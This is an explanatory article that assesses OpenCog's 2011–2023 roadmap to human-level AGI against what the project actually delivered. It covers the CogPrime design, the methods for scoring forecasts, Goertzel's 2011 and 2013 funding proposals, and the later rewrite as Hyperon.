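# OpenCog's roadmaps to human-level AI and Ben Goertzel's timeline predictions

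## OpenCog, its design, and how a dated forecast is judged

OpenCog is an open-source software project that set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many kinds of task, whereas most AI systems of the time handled only one. Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician and AI researcher, has led the project since it began in 2008. Around 2011 its developers published a roadmap that predicted AGI at the level of an adult human in 2019–2021, and Goertzel has been predicting since at least 2001 that such a system would arrive soon. The roadmap's dates have now passed, so its forecast can be compared with what happened.

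### From Webmind to OpenCog

OpenCog descends from Webmind Inc., a dot-com start-up that Goertzel and five friends founded in New York in 1997, at first under the name Intelligenesis. Goertzel recalled in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001) that they planned to create the first truly intelligent computer program and then sell it. The seed money would last about three months, so in the meantime they took on what looked like an easier problem, predicting the financial markets from the news.

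Goertzel was chief technology officer of Webmind Inc. In *The Webmind AI Engine* (2001), he put its AI team at 50 scientists and engineers on four continents at its peak. The short history in OpenCog's roadmap gives "over 40", and Goertzel's curriculum vitae lists more than 80 people under his management, presumably including the engineers who worked on products. According to the company's notice of its likely bankruptcy, an overseas media firm called off a multimillion-dollar investment in the spring of 2001 while arranging the wire transfer. Webmind closed on 2 April with its AI unfinished, though Goertzel thought two more years of funding would be enough to finish a first version.

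Cognitive Bioscience's *Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001) lists about a dozen of the staff in a new venture, led by Goertzel, to analyse gene data. The more important successor was Novamente LLC, where Goertzel was chief executive and chief scientist from 2001 to 2011, with a team of 15 programmers and scientists and two sales staff. Novamente wrote a new system, the Novamente Cognition Engine, which was inspired by Webmind's but differed from it considerably. The company supported itself largely through contract work, including virtual dogs for an online world and search tools for US Army intelligence.

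OpenCog dates from 2008. Novamente and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), extracted parts of the Novamente code, cleaned them up and released them publicly. Goertzel founded the OpenCog Foundation and chaired it. Volunteers could contribute, but the paid core was small. Goertzel lists three Hong Kong grants between 2010 and 2016 that each paid for six or seven programmers. On those numbers, when OpenCog forecast a date for human-level AGI in 2011, it had far fewer paid staff than the company that had run out of money ten years earlier.

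### CogPrime in outline

OpenCog is the software that would one day run CogPrime, Goertzel's design for a complete mind. Only part of the design existed in code when he summarised it in *CogPrime Overview* (2012). He defines general intelligence there as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments "using limited resources". The limit matters because, with unlimited computing power, a very simple program could in theory be as intelligent as one liked, so Goertzel sees efficiency as the whole difficulty. He bets that no single algorithm is efficient enough, but that several known ones could be if combined in the right way.

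OpenCog's components share a memory called the Atomspace, which is structured as a network. Its nodes represent concepts, objects, words or numbers, and its links represent the relations between them. A link can join more than two nodes and can also point to another link, so the network can hold statements about statements. To record that cats eat mice, for example, the software links the predicate "eat" to an ordered list of "cat" and "mouse". Nodes and links also have a truth value, which gives a probability and the weight of evidence behind it, and an attention value, which gives the item's current and long-term importance.

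Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) applies rules of logic to uncertain facts and calculates how certain the conclusion is from the certainty of the premises. MOSES (Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search) evolves small programs. It scores a population of candidates on task performance and brevity, builds a statistical model of the good ones, and generates new candidates from that model. Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) allocates processor time using an artificial currency. Items in the Atomspace hold this currency and pass some of it to associated items, and processor time goes to the items that hold the most.

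Goertzel ties this together with a formula:

Context ∧ Procedure → Goal

This means that if the context holds and the system carries out the procedure, it will reach the goal with probability p. The system learns by filling in whichever piece is missing. When a virtual dog's owner says "fetch" beside a ball, the context and the goal (pleasing the owner) are known, and MOSES searches for the procedure. If the goal is food and the procedure is begging, PLN looks for a context in which begging is likely to work, such as the presence of a friendly person. PLN can also estimate p for a complete formula.

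Both searches quickly become enormous. If ten steps are possible at each point in a chain of reasoning, there are a million possible six-step chains, and the number of possible programs also grows rapidly with their length. Goertzel calls his proposed solution cognitive synergy. When one algorithm gets stuck, the system converts the problem into a form another algorithm can handle, then converts the answer back.

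Goertzel gives the example of a robot in a preschool that has to judge whether a new playmate, Bob, will become a regular visitor. PLN works backwards from the question. It lists the rules and stored facts that might help answer it, rates each by how well similar inferences went in the past, and follows the promising ones. None looks promising here, because the robot knows so little about Bob. The system therefore lists people who became regulars and people who did not, and uses MOSES to find a procedure that tells the two groups apart. Suppose MOSES finds that older men in ties tend not to come back. The system translates this into a logical rule and returns it to PLN. Bob is an older man in a tuxedo, which the rule does not cover. But PLN can reason that a tuxedo is formal dress, much like a tie, and conclude that Bob will probably not become a regular.

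It is a neat story, and it is a thought experiment. For the trick to save any effort, the detour has to be cheaper than pressing on. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) contains a mathematical version of the idea, with a definition of being "stuck" and an inequality between the costs of different routes to a result. Put very roughly, the condition is:

cost of converting the problem + cost of solving it there + cost of converting the answer back < cost of carrying on as before

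Goertzel acknowledges that conversion can take a lot of computation. MOSES also faces its own combinatorial explosion and might never reach the ties.

### A timetable that rested on a hypothesis

In the 2012 overview, Goertzel called the synergies "absolutely critical" and wrote that without them the algorithms would succumb to combinatorial explosion. He also wrote that he and his colleagues had proved no theorems about the synergies and had observed them "only in simple cases so far". Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues also presented the idea as a hypothesis in their AI conference paper *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning*. Goertzel described his 2017 formal treatment, *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, as only a hopeful step towards proving something.

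An ordinary engineering plan lists tasks that people know how to do and estimates how long they will take. OpenCog's plan also depended on synergy working at scale. If it does, what remains is to write, tune and teach the system, and an estimate in years at least makes sense. If it doesn't, extra programmers and extra years will yield more components that each get stuck. The developers acknowledged this in the roadmap, with a caveat that the timeline might stretch substantially if the design was not at least approximately correct.

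Goertzel and his OpenCog colleague Jared Wigmore argued in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011) that measuring such progress might be close to impossible. They imagined that human-level AGI needs ten components. A system with eight of them would be badly impaired, and one with six or seven might hardly be able to do anything. If, on each task, some simple, specialised program does better than the system with six or seven components, that system will lose every interim test. A weak result halfway through therefore need not mean that the project is on the wrong path.

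The argument is coherent, but if poor interim results count for little against the plan, outsiders will find it hard to tell a project on course from one that is failing until the final date arrives. Goertzel and Wigmore denied that they wanted to escape testing, and a year later Goertzel himself gave interim evidence some weight. He suggested a looser measure, under which good results in half of fourteen areas of competence, drawn largely from child psychology, would amount to "very substantial progress".

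Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, raised a harder problem in the comments under Goertzel and Wigmore's essay. He argued that a small improvement in behaviour might require a huge and perhaps unfindable change in the underlying mechanisms, so that tuning stalls and nobody on the team can tell why. Goertzel agreed that the difficulty also arose within the components but thought that careful analysis could still find designs that work. Even if Goertzel was right about the design, Loosemore's objection matters for a timetable, because nobody can predict when they will finish a system they cannot tune.

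### Tools for judging a forecast

OpenCog's roadmap is a project forecast, which gives a date by which one team will build something, while a field forecast gives a date by which anyone will. If OpenCog had built human-level AGI in 2020, every field forecast for 2020 would also have come true. A field forecast can also come true through another team's work, so a person's probability for the project should never be higher than their probability for the field by the same date. OpenCog's failure to deliver therefore cannot refute a field forecast, and a rival's success would not vindicate CogPrime.

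Either kind of forecast needs a criterion for when human-level AGI has been reached. Goertzel and Wigmore mention several, including passing as a human in a text chat and sending a robot through university on the same terms as other students. These criteria are so different that a forecaster who does not choose one in advance can later claim success, or deny failure, by picking whichever suits.

The horizon of a forecast is the number of years from when someone makes it to the date they predict. It is most informative when the same person forecasts repeatedly. Someone who in 2000 expects an event in 2010, and in 2010 expects it in 2020, still has a horizon of ten years, so the event is no closer by their own estimate. If the second forecast had been for 2013, the first would still have been wrong, but the horizon would have shrunk from ten years to three, as one would expect if the event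 were really approaching.

Many of the dates in OpenCog's history were conditional, usually on funding. Suppose a team announces in 2010 that if it gets $10 million by the end of 2011, it has an 80 per cent chance of finishing by 2020. Investors give it $1 million, and by 2020 it hasn't finished. If the team had simply promised a system by 2020, it would have been wrong. But its forecast applied only if it received the $10 million, so the forecast was never tested.

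A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the team gets the money and finishes the system, its forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it gets the money but does not finish the system, the forecast scores 0.8² = 0.64. If it does not get the money, the forecast cannot be scored as right or wrong.

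The forecast of an 80 per cent chance by 2020 could still mislead, because it assumed the team would raise the money. Suppose the team privately gave itself a 25 per cent chance of raising the money, and a 10 per cent chance of finishing by 2020 without it. Its overall chance of finishing by 2020 would then be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 27.5 per cent. Anyone who remembered only "80 per cent by 2020" would have in mind a probability nearly three times as high as the team's own estimate.

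People must also be able to check a condition separately from the result. They can check whether a project received a given sum by a given date, but not whether it had "sufficient funding", since any shortfall can serve as an excuse afterwards. The roadmap's condition that the design be roughly correct is even weaker, because the most obvious sign of a wrong design would be that no AGI appeared. It is fairer to treat that condition as part of the developers' claim.

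The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. People who plan a project by listing its steps and adding up the time for each tend to underestimate how long it will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. The time those similar projects took is usually a better predictor. If a team's task list adds up to three years but comparable projects took between six and ten, eight years is a better first guess than three, and the team needs a specific reason to go lower.

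Webmind fits the pattern. Goertzel admitted in 2001 that real machine intelligence was "taking longer than I'd initially projected". He had started with a largely theoretical design, some simple prototypes and no experience of large-scale software engineering, and he then ran into many ordinary engineering problems that the design had not covered.

The same month, in his overview of the Webmind engine, Goertzel reviewed earlier attempts at general AI. Cyc tried to write down common sense in formal logic, Thinking Machines built brain-like parallel computers, Allen Newell's Soar treated thought as problem-solving, and Japan ran its Fifth Generation programme. He found a particular fault in each, often the absence of a proper theory of mind, and believed that Webmind had what they lacked. To an outsider, these were four serious attempts, none of which had produced a general intelligence.

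Such a list contains no successes, so it can't give an average time to completion. It shows only that the job takes longer than those projects lasted, and the first success at anything comes after a run of failures. The list is a reason for later dates and wider ranges, mainly in forecasts about a single project. A forecast about the whole field also depends on other people's work, so the same person can be badly wrong about their own project and much more accurate about the field.

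## The 2011–2023 roadmap and what OpenCog delivered

OpenCog's developers set out their forecast around 2011 on a short web page headed "OpenCog Roadmap: 2011-2023". The text survives on the website Next Big Future and in a three-page printout from OpenCog's site. The US Justice Department released the printout with its files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein, whose foundation gave the project money.

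The developers divided the twelve years into six stages. The table lists the main promises for each stage and what OpenCog produced. For three stages, it also lists another team's system that has since done something similar.

| Stage | Promised | Produced by OpenCog | Example from another team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Game characters with "toddler-level" intelligence and simple English; OpenCog 1.0 | Software for a game character, with planning and imitation learning; no sign of toddler-level intelligence; release of 1.0 unclear | SIMA 2, Google DeepMind (2025): converses and follows instructions in 3D games |
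| 2013–14 | A complete, integrated "proto-AGI" mind; robot control; language learned from experience; OpenCog 2.0 | Separate components and game-character work; release of 2.0 unclear | |
| 2015–16 | Agents that learn language from people in virtual worlds; humanoid robots outside the laboratory; first experiments in theorem proving | Chatbots and control software for humanoid robots; theorem proving unclear | AlphaProof, Google DeepMind (2024): solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad |
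| 2017–18 | An artificial scientist running a small molecular biology laboratory; a household robot; a virtual assistant | Software for analysing genetic data; chatbots; later, part of the dialogue and control system of a care robot | Coscientist, Carnegie Mellon University (2023): planned and ran chemistry experiments with laboratory robots |
| 2019–21 | "Full-On Human Level AGI" | Nothing of the kind | |
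| 2021–23 | Advanced self-improvement | Nothing of the kind | |

For the reasoning behind each step, the developers referred readers to a book manuscript, *Building Better Minds*. Goertzel had announced in *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010) that the two volumes were "basically done" and that a scientific publisher should bring them out in 2011. They appeared in 2014 as *Engineering General Intelligence*, three years later than he expected, although the book was already written and publishing a book is far more predictable than building a mind.

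### A child in a virtual world, 2009–2012

In an earlier roadmap, for 2009–2011, OpenCog's developers proposed an agent with roughly the common sense of a young child that would live in a virtual world and talk about what happened there. In one of their sample conversations, a person puts a ball under a red cup while the agent watches, and then a newcomer called Bob arrives. The person asks which cup Bob will say the ball is under. The agent says it doesn't know, because Bob didn't see the ball go under the cup. In a harder example, the agent watches two people playing catch and acts out the game with blocks.

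The developers wanted the agent to do this reliably, and said a few staged examples would not count. They thought no existing AI came close, but believed their software already had all the ingredients and "just" needed some extending, fine-tuning and integrating (the quotation marks around "just" are theirs).

By March 2011 they had a more detailed plan for the next two years, OpenCog's *Roadmap*, on the project's wiki. It had five milestones:

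- **v0.4, 15 July 2011.** A character learns from a human player in a simple world of blocks, and answers questions in rudimentary English. The team would show a video of five to ten minutes at the AGI-11 conference, plus a live demonstration that they did not expect to be very robust.
- **v0.5, 1 October 2011.** The same abilities work more dependably, and outsiders can download and install the software.
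- **v0.6, 1 March 2012.** The character plays hide-and-seek, and between rounds it builds things to hide behind.
- **v0.7, 1 June 2012.** The team makes the hide-and-seek version more robust and flexible.
- **v1.0, 31 December 2012.** Game developers get an engine for creating their own intelligent characters.

Hide-and-seek is a sensible test, since a player has to work out what the seeker can see and knows. But the agent needed much the same ability for the 2009 conversation about Bob and the cups, which was part of the earlier plan's first phase. Other work was also behind schedule. In 2009 the developers had scheduled the link between PLN, the reasoning component, and ECAN, which allocates attention, for the first phase, but in the new plan it was due in March 2012. They had scheduled the integration of PLN with MOSES, the program-learning component, for the second phase, but it was now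 due by the end of 2012.

That last delay matters most because cognitive synergy depends on such links, and the developers gave a date for human-level AGI before they had made this one. In March 2011 their virtual characters learned behaviour with hill-climbing instead of MOSES. Hill-climbing is a simple method that makes small changes and keeps the ones that help.

It is hard to establish how much of the two-year plan the team completed. Around spring 2011, developers commenting on *Ben Goertzel on Charity*, Kruel's post on the discussion site LessWrong, said that OpenCog could run a virtual pet, though the user needed both Linux and Windows, and that it controlled a small Nao robot in a Chinese laboratory. When AGI-11 opened that August, the developers wrote on their blog, excerpted in Open Hub's *News*, that they had been busy with the game-world software and had put something together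 for the occasion.

OpenCog's *Releases* (2015) provides better evidence. Its September 2015 entry is a snapshot of the old game-character code, which contained a planner for the character's actions, imitation learning based on MOSES, and a tool for monitoring the character's simulated psychology. So the team did build a fair part of what it had planned. It remains unclear whether the character ever played hide-and-seek as described, or whether the developers ever released a version 1.0.

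Nothing suggests that OpenCog reached the level of a toddler, except perhaps in a very loose sense of the word, which may be the sense its developers intended. *AGI Toddler Project*, a draft funding proposal by Goertzel and Yu, offered "human toddler level" AGI for $3 million by 2015, three years after the roadmap's toddler-level game characters were due.

### From game characters to robots, 2013–2023

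According to the project's description in Google's *GSoC/GCI Archive*, OpenCog in 2014 had a team in Hong Kong working on game characters, a new laboratory in Addis Ababa with a staff of five, and other developers applying the software to commercial and government projects. Under the roadmap, OpenCog was to have a complete, integrated mind that year. Yet *From here to AGI*, a new roadmap that Goertzel and Yu presented at a conference the same year, described the field's AGI designs as "partially implemented and inadequately tested". They were writing about such designs in general, but they are unlikely to have chosen those words if OpenCog had been an exception.

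The following year the developers removed the game-character code from the main codebase, keeping the snapshot "for consultation and pillaging if needed". By then, according to the roadmap, agents in virtual worlds should have been starting to learn language from the people they met. The developers worked instead on humanoid robots, including Sophia, made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics.

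The roadmap also scheduled humanoid robots outside the laboratory for 2015–16, and this is where OpenCog came closest to its schedule. According to the README file in OpenCog's original code repository, the robots ran on several chatbots, a "crude" language-processing pipeline, and software for choosing actions. One of the chatbots, Ghost, could take in visual information and control a robot's movements. It was compatible with ChatScript, a language for writing a chatbot's conversational rules by hand. This was useful engineering, but it was far from producing a robot that learns to speak from experience.

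Theorem proving is harder to judge because the developers had promised only "initial experimentation", and very little work could have met that milestone. In a later blog post, Goertzel wrote that common-sense reasoning had been higher on his research agenda than mathematics, though he thought the same work should help with proofs. Several other milestones were worded as loosely. For 2013–14, the developers said they would "seek to establish" OpenCog in the teaching of at least six universities, which they could do even if no university agreed.

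The promises for 2017–18 were much more concrete. The artificial scientist would design its own experiments, operate the equipment, analyse the results and describe them in English. The closest project on OpenCog's GitHub page is a system for analysing genetic and protein data. Two biology ventures used it, but it did not run a laboratory.

The household robot would do basic chores on spoken or written instructions and share what it learned with other robots. The nearest candidate was Grace, a robot for the care of the elderly. In *AGI Discussion Forum* (2021), a thread on the project's mailing list, Goertzel mentioned that OpenCog formed part of Grace's dialogue and control system. The virtual assistant would accompany its employer around the internet and give intelligent advice. OpenCog had chatbots, but there is no sign that any of them did this.

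The developers listed three tasks under human-level AGI for 2019–21. They would combine the specialised agents of the previous stage into one mind, assess whether its goals would stay stable as it modified itself, and teach it enough programming to improve parts of its own code. The Singularity Institute would advise on the risks. One developer said on LessWrong that he had added this role to keep the system friendly. None of the tasks includes a test of human-level intelligence, so a team could have finished all three and still disagreed about whether it had reached that level.

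By 2021 the maintainers had moved the most useful parts of the original codebase elsewhere and declared the rest obsolete. Some of it no longer compiled. They wrote in the README that AGI was a stated goal of the project, but that the contents of the repository were "very far from that". In the roadmap's last stage, the system was supposed to try improving itself in a constrained environment, but there was no system to attempt this.

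One part of the original design, the shared memory called the Atomspace, was still active and supported in 2025. OpenCog's wiki page *The Open Cognition Project* describes it as a graph database with a query engine more capable than popular commercial ones. This is the maintainers' own assessment, but people still use the database after more than fifteen years, which is a real result, though not the one the roadmap planned.

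### Money, staff and the design

The developers warned that some tasks on the roadmap would happen earlier or later than planned, because the money came from many funders with their own goals. They said more funding could speed up the work, and that the timeline held only if the design was roughly right.

The warning about funding was fair. A developer wrote on LessWrong that, apart from some students in China, only the Hong Kong team could concentrate on OpenCog. Everyone else contributed through loosely related contracts, which did not always help the project. In 2019, Goertzel acknowledged in *The future of AGI*, a discussion on an AI mailing list, that OpenCog had not attracted the money or made the progress he had hoped for.

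Lack of money does not explain everything, though, because the developers had already allowed for a small team. They wrote that they could have begun many of the 2013–14 tasks at once but had put them off because they were short of staff. More money would have brought the dates forward, but the developers admitted they had not put much effort into estimating by how much. In the two-year plan, they expected to reach most milestones with the funding they had. The main exceptions were in computer vision and language, for which they hoped to raise money to hire people. They did not list integrating PLN with MOSES among the exceptions.

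People still disagree about whether the design was roughly correct. Matt Mahoney, another member of the mailing list, argued in 2019 that MOSES and the vision system had never run on hardware powerful enough for anything beyond toy problems, and that the Atomspace scaled poorly across many machines. Goertzel replied that the basic architecture and ideas "remain sound", and pointed out that neural networks had also disappointed their inventors in the 1960s and 1970s but succeeded once the money and hardware became available.

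It is a reasonable defence of the design, and Mahoney's point about hardware supports it a little, since an idea can fail on a weak computer and work on a strong one. But it is a poor defence of the timetable, because neural networks took decades to succeed. If OpenCog is in a similar position, its developers had no good reason to expect human-level AGI within about ten years.

OpenCog's current GitHub page, which gives the long-standing developer Linas Vepstas as its contact, lists PLN, the attention system and the original MOSES under "fossils", abandoned experiments that were "educational and fun, but turned out to be unworkable". Because this assessment comes from people who know the code, it is strong evidence against the versions that OpenCog built, but it is weaker evidence against the ideas. According to the same page, the fossils contain parts worth salvaging, and Goertzel has carried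 the design forward into a rewrite called Hyperon.

The roadmap gave no probability that the design was right and named no result that would have shown it to be wrong. The integration of PLN and MOSES would have made a good test. For example, the roadmap could have committed the project to pushing back the later dates if the two together could not solve hide-and-seek problems faster than either could alone by the end of 2012. Failure would then have given a warning six years before human-level AGI was due.

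### The argument on LessWrong

The roadmap met with scepticism at the time. When Kruel asked Goertzel which charity he would give $100,000 to, Goertzel chose OpenCog. In the comments under Kruel's post, one critic said he could not take seriously anyone who proposed to build AGI within a few years. Even with the right general idea, he wrote, building AGI with the software methods of the day would be like building an aeroplane with Neolithic tools.

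Another commenter objected that people understand both aeroplanes and Neolithic tools, but nobody understands what AGI requires, so nobody should be confident about how hard it is. The critic accepted that he could not be certain, but replied that for OpenCog to succeed, an AGI program would have to be simple enough to write with existing methods, and OpenCog's team would have to know how to write it. He thought each condition unlikely, and the combination "vanishingly unlikely".

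Joel Pitt, an OpenCog developer, replied that the roadmap did not promise AGI in a "few years", and that the tools would never improve if everyone waited for someone else to build them. The critic responded by quoting the line about 2019–2021, and said that being able to build an AGI within a decade was an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence.

A colleague of Pitt's in Hong Kong responded by pointing to OpenCog's papers and talks, which he said combined intuitive arguments, mathematics and experimental results. They did not prove that the design would work, but he considered them good evidence. He also said that the design needed no major new conceptual breakthroughs, but that was the point in dispute, since cognitive synergy was still a hypothesis.

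The critic was right about OpenCog. His broader claim about software is harder to assess, because the most capable AI systems since then have come mainly from training large neural networks on huge amounts of data rather than from engineers writing and connecting the parts of a mind by hand. The objection that nobody knew how hard AGI would be was also sound, but that uncertainty supports a wide range of dates, and the roadmap gave a three-year window.

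One participant estimated from his own graph that the claim had about a 12 per cent chance of being true, and called it ambitious but "not that extraordinary". Under the squared-error rule, that forecast scores 0.12², or about 0.014, while giving the roadmap an 80 per cent chance would have scored 0.64.

Pitt's colleague was more cautious than the roadmap he was defending. He wrote that it was "not realistic to estimate the exact number of years", but that with adequate funding the work was unlikely to take more than about 20. That would mean finishing by about 2031. He did not say how much funding would be adequate.

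## The funding proposals of 2011 and 2013, and the rewrite as Hyperon

OpenCog's developers blamed part of their slow progress on a shortage of money. That claim is hard to check without an estimate of how much would have been enough. Goertzel gave two estimates, $3 million in 2011 and $80 million at the end of 2013.

### Three million dollars for a toddler

In the 2011 draft, *OpenCog AGI Toddler Project*, Goertzel and Gino Yu of Hong Kong Polytechnic University proposed building a system with roughly the general intelligence of a child of three or four. It would control characters in a virtual world and small humanoid robots. They wanted about 15 full-time staff for four years from January 2012, at a total cost of $750,000 a year. Costs were low in Hong Kong, where they budgeted $25,000 a year for a new developer.

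Goertzel and Yu wrote that the existing code implemented "roughly 40%" of the design, and that the project would complete the rest. They didn't explain how they had measured this. Counting planned components also doesn't measure how difficult they are to build, and the developers had yet to connect PLN with MOSES.

The yearly plan was more specific. By the end of 2012, the agent would hold simple conversations about its surroundings and build things, such as a bridge, from blocks for its own purposes. In 2013, it would apply what it had learned from watching one unfamiliar kind of small animal to a second kind. In 2014, it would learn to use an object in the virtual world and then quickly understand a similar one in the robot laboratory. In 2015, it would learn a game such as tag by watching and talking. These are good tests because most of them require the agent to apply knowledge in a new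 situation.

Goertzel and Yu expected the toddler to have little practical use, but they wanted it to be a "Sputnik of AGI", a demonstration so striking that governments and companies would pay for the rest of the work. They conjectured that "Human Level Plus" AGI, with the common sense of an ordinary person and some skills beyond any person's, might then follow around 2023. That date therefore depended on a second sum, much larger than the $3 million, which they did not estimate and for which they had not yet found funders.

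### Eighty million dollars for an adult

Goertzel addressed the second plan, *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal* (2013), to Jeffrey Epstein's foundation. He asked for 80 scientists and engineers for eight years, at about $9 million a year. In the first five years, they would finish the design and produce a system with the general intelligence of a three- to five-year-old child. In the last three, they would turn it into an "AGI Scientist" with the general intelligence of an adult and the ability to improve its own algorithms.

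He expected the last three years to be easier, since the staff would have solved the hardest problems in the first phase and would now mainly be teaching the system. By the eighth year, it would score well on an ordinary adult IQ test, prove theorems in all areas of undergraduate mathematics, and design biology experiments at the level of a graduate student. These final goals were much clearer than the public roadmap's.

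The tests for the earlier years were less clear. Goertzel wanted to measure progress with "AIQ" tests, which would adapt the ideas behind children's IQ tests to game characters and robots. These tests existed only in outline, so the project would have had to develop them before using them.

Goertzel also listed what OpenCog still lacked. PLN and the attention system now worked together, but the developers still had to integrate MOSES with PLN so that MOSES could learn from its own earlier searches. OpenCog could not carry out several procedures at once and settle conflicts between them, and it had very little ability to steer a conversation. Its program for finding patterns in the Atomspace was a prototype that did not scale.

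### Fifteen times the price in two years

| | 2011 draft | 2013 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First goal | Child of 3–4 | Child of 3–5 |
| Staff | About 15 | 80 |
| Time to first goal | 4 years | 5 years |
| Work to first goal | About 60 person-years | About 400 person-years |
| Cost to first goal | $3 million | About $45 million |
| Adult level | Around 2023 | About 2022, if work began in early 2014 |

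The 2013 figures are rough. Goertzel planned to hire gradually in the first year, so the work would total a little under 400 person-years. In his budget table, the entries for staff, advisers and hardware add up to about $42 million over the first five years, but the annual totals add up to $52 million.

According to the table, the amount of work rose by a factor of about 6.7, and the cost of each person-year rose by a factor of 2.25, from $50,000 to $112,500. Multiplying the two factors gives the fifteenfold increase.

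The increase in cost per person is easier to explain, because Goertzel had assumed American salaries. He also offered a cheaper version, with perhaps 15 experts in the United States or somewhere equally expensive and the other staff at iCog Labs, a software company in Addis Ababa. He estimated that this would cost $2.5–3 million a year, or $12.5–15 million over the first five years, which is four or five times the 2011 budget instead of fifteen times.

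The second plan also had a wider scope. It included four five-person teams that had no equivalent in the 2011 plan, working on genetic data, text and image mining, automated programming and theorem proving. Even without those teams, it called for 60 people working for five years, or 300 person-years, which is five times the earlier estimate.

In the second plan, the game character was due to match a three-year-old after three years, and only the robot needed all five. Even over three years, sixty people would put in 180 person-years, which is still three times the 2011 figure, and that figure included the robot.

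The estimate should have fallen from the first proposal to the second, since a team in Hong Kong was working on OpenCog throughout. Goertzel may have learned that the job was bigger than he had thought. He may also have fitted each plan to what he hoped a funder would pay, or wanted a larger team to improve the odds. He gave no probability of success in either document, so it is impossible to tell. But if the second estimate was roughly right, the first was far too low. If a donor had funded the toddler project in 2012, the money would have paid for 15 to 33 per cent of the work Goertzel later thought necessary, depending on which of these comparisons one uses.

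The projected date for adult-level AGI hardly moved, even though the estimated cost of child-level AGI had risen so much. Goertzel and Yu allowed about eight years between the two stages in 2011, and Goertzel allowed three in 2013. A bigger staff could speed up programming, but he expected this phase to consist mainly of teaching, where extra staff would probably help less. He admitted that it was difficult to project how fast such a system would learn.

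The 2014 conference roadmap by Goertzel and Yu covered the same six areas of application. They acknowledged the "profound difficulty" of estimating how long such a project would take, but projected that it could be complete "in a decade or less", or by 2024. This is a little more cautious than eight years, though it doesn't rule out the earlier date.

### The money that came

There is no sign that anyone funded the $80 million plan. Two weeks before the date on the plan, Goertzel told Epstein in an email, *Publicity, funding, book published, AGI, etc* (2013), that people kept congratulating him on a "funding windfall" from the foundation and that he had to disappoint them. The South China Morning Post found in the released emails that Epstein gave at least $113,000 to support OpenCog between 2010 and 2015.

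In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel described the research funding from Epstein's foundations as modest. According to the Vashon Beachcomber's *Islander bankrolled by Epstein on and off for nearly two decades* (2026), his examples from 2015 include $35,000 to match a Hong Kong government grant and $30,000 for longevity research. The article also reports that the foundation gave $100,000 to Humanity Plus, a non-profit in which Goertzel holds a senior post. Some of this money may already be counted in the $113,000.

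The Hong Kong government gave much more. Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026) puts its grants at HK$8.9 million or more (about $1.14 million). One of them, described in LittleSis' *Funded by Ben Goertzel*, paid six programmers in 2013–14 to work on OpenCog for toy robots. According to LittleSis, the government's Innovation and Technology Fund supplied 90 per cent of the money and Goertzel's company Novamente supplied 10 per cent. Small private donations therefore mattered, because each dollar could bring in nine from the government. An earlier two-year project on game characters had a budget of $380,000, and its announcement, also on LittleSis, called it the largest funded OpenCog research project up to then.

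Spread over 2010 to 2016, the $1.14 million comes to less than $200,000 a year, about a quarter of what the toddler project needed. The shortfall in labour was smaller. If the two later grants each ran for two years, at six or seven programmers per grant, they paid for 24 to 28 person-years, a little under half of the 60 in the toddler proposal. The programmers also had to deliver toy robots and a smartphone assistant, whereas the toddler project would have let them concentrate on general intelligence.

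In 2017 Goertzel founded SingularityNET to run a decentralised marketplace for AI services, and that December it sold cryptocurrency tokens. Press reports at the time put the proceeds at about $36 million, twelve times the toddler budget and more than the $20–24 million that the cheaper 2013 plan would have cost over its eight years.

Not all of this money was for OpenCog. In Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 interview, Goertzel said that SingularityNET had focused largely on infrastructure for running AGI across many computers without a central owner. It is unclear how much of the token money paid for research on the AGI itself. Still, priorities were part of the difficulty after 2017, since an organisation led by Goertzel had raised money on roughly the scale he had asked for and had spent much of its effort on infrastructure instead.

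### Why OpenCog became Hyperon

Around 2020, several OpenCog developers concluded that they should rebuild the system almost from scratch. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) gives scalability and ease of use as the main reasons. Two of the developers had connected OpenCog to Torch, a library for building neural networks, and found the combination inefficient because OpenCog was much slower than the neural software. They also had new mathematical ideas they wanted to build in from the start.

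Hyperon keeps the Atomspace and adds a programming language called MeTTa. Suppose the Atomspace contains the statements "Sam is a frog", "Tom is a cat" and "Sophia is a robot". A MeTTa program can search for the pattern "x is a robot", find Sophia, and produce the new statement "I know Sophia the robot". The program is stored in the Atomspace alongside the facts, so other programs can search and rewrite it in the same way. The system could not examine its reasoning rules as part of its own knowledge if they were written in an ordinary language such as Python. The developers want it to examine them because they hope it will eventually redesign itself.

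In 2023, Goertzel and colleagues wrote that the software lacked many aspects of general intelligence found in ordinary one-year-olds. The 2011 draft had promised a system with a toddler's intelligence by 2015. Goertzel added that OpenCog had "pretty much failed" to attract a large community of developers, partly because it had never been easy to use. The group still saw an opportunity to reach human-level AGI in "3-10 years", that is, between 2026 and 2033.

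They scheduled an alpha version, an early release for testing, for around the end of March 2024. Mitchell (2025), in *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development*, reported an alpha release in November 2025, about 20 months later. Mitchell described its Atomspace and MeTTa as improved versions, so parts of the system had probably come out earlier. Goertzel said at the release that both were now "extremely fast and scalable" and that work remained on the framework.

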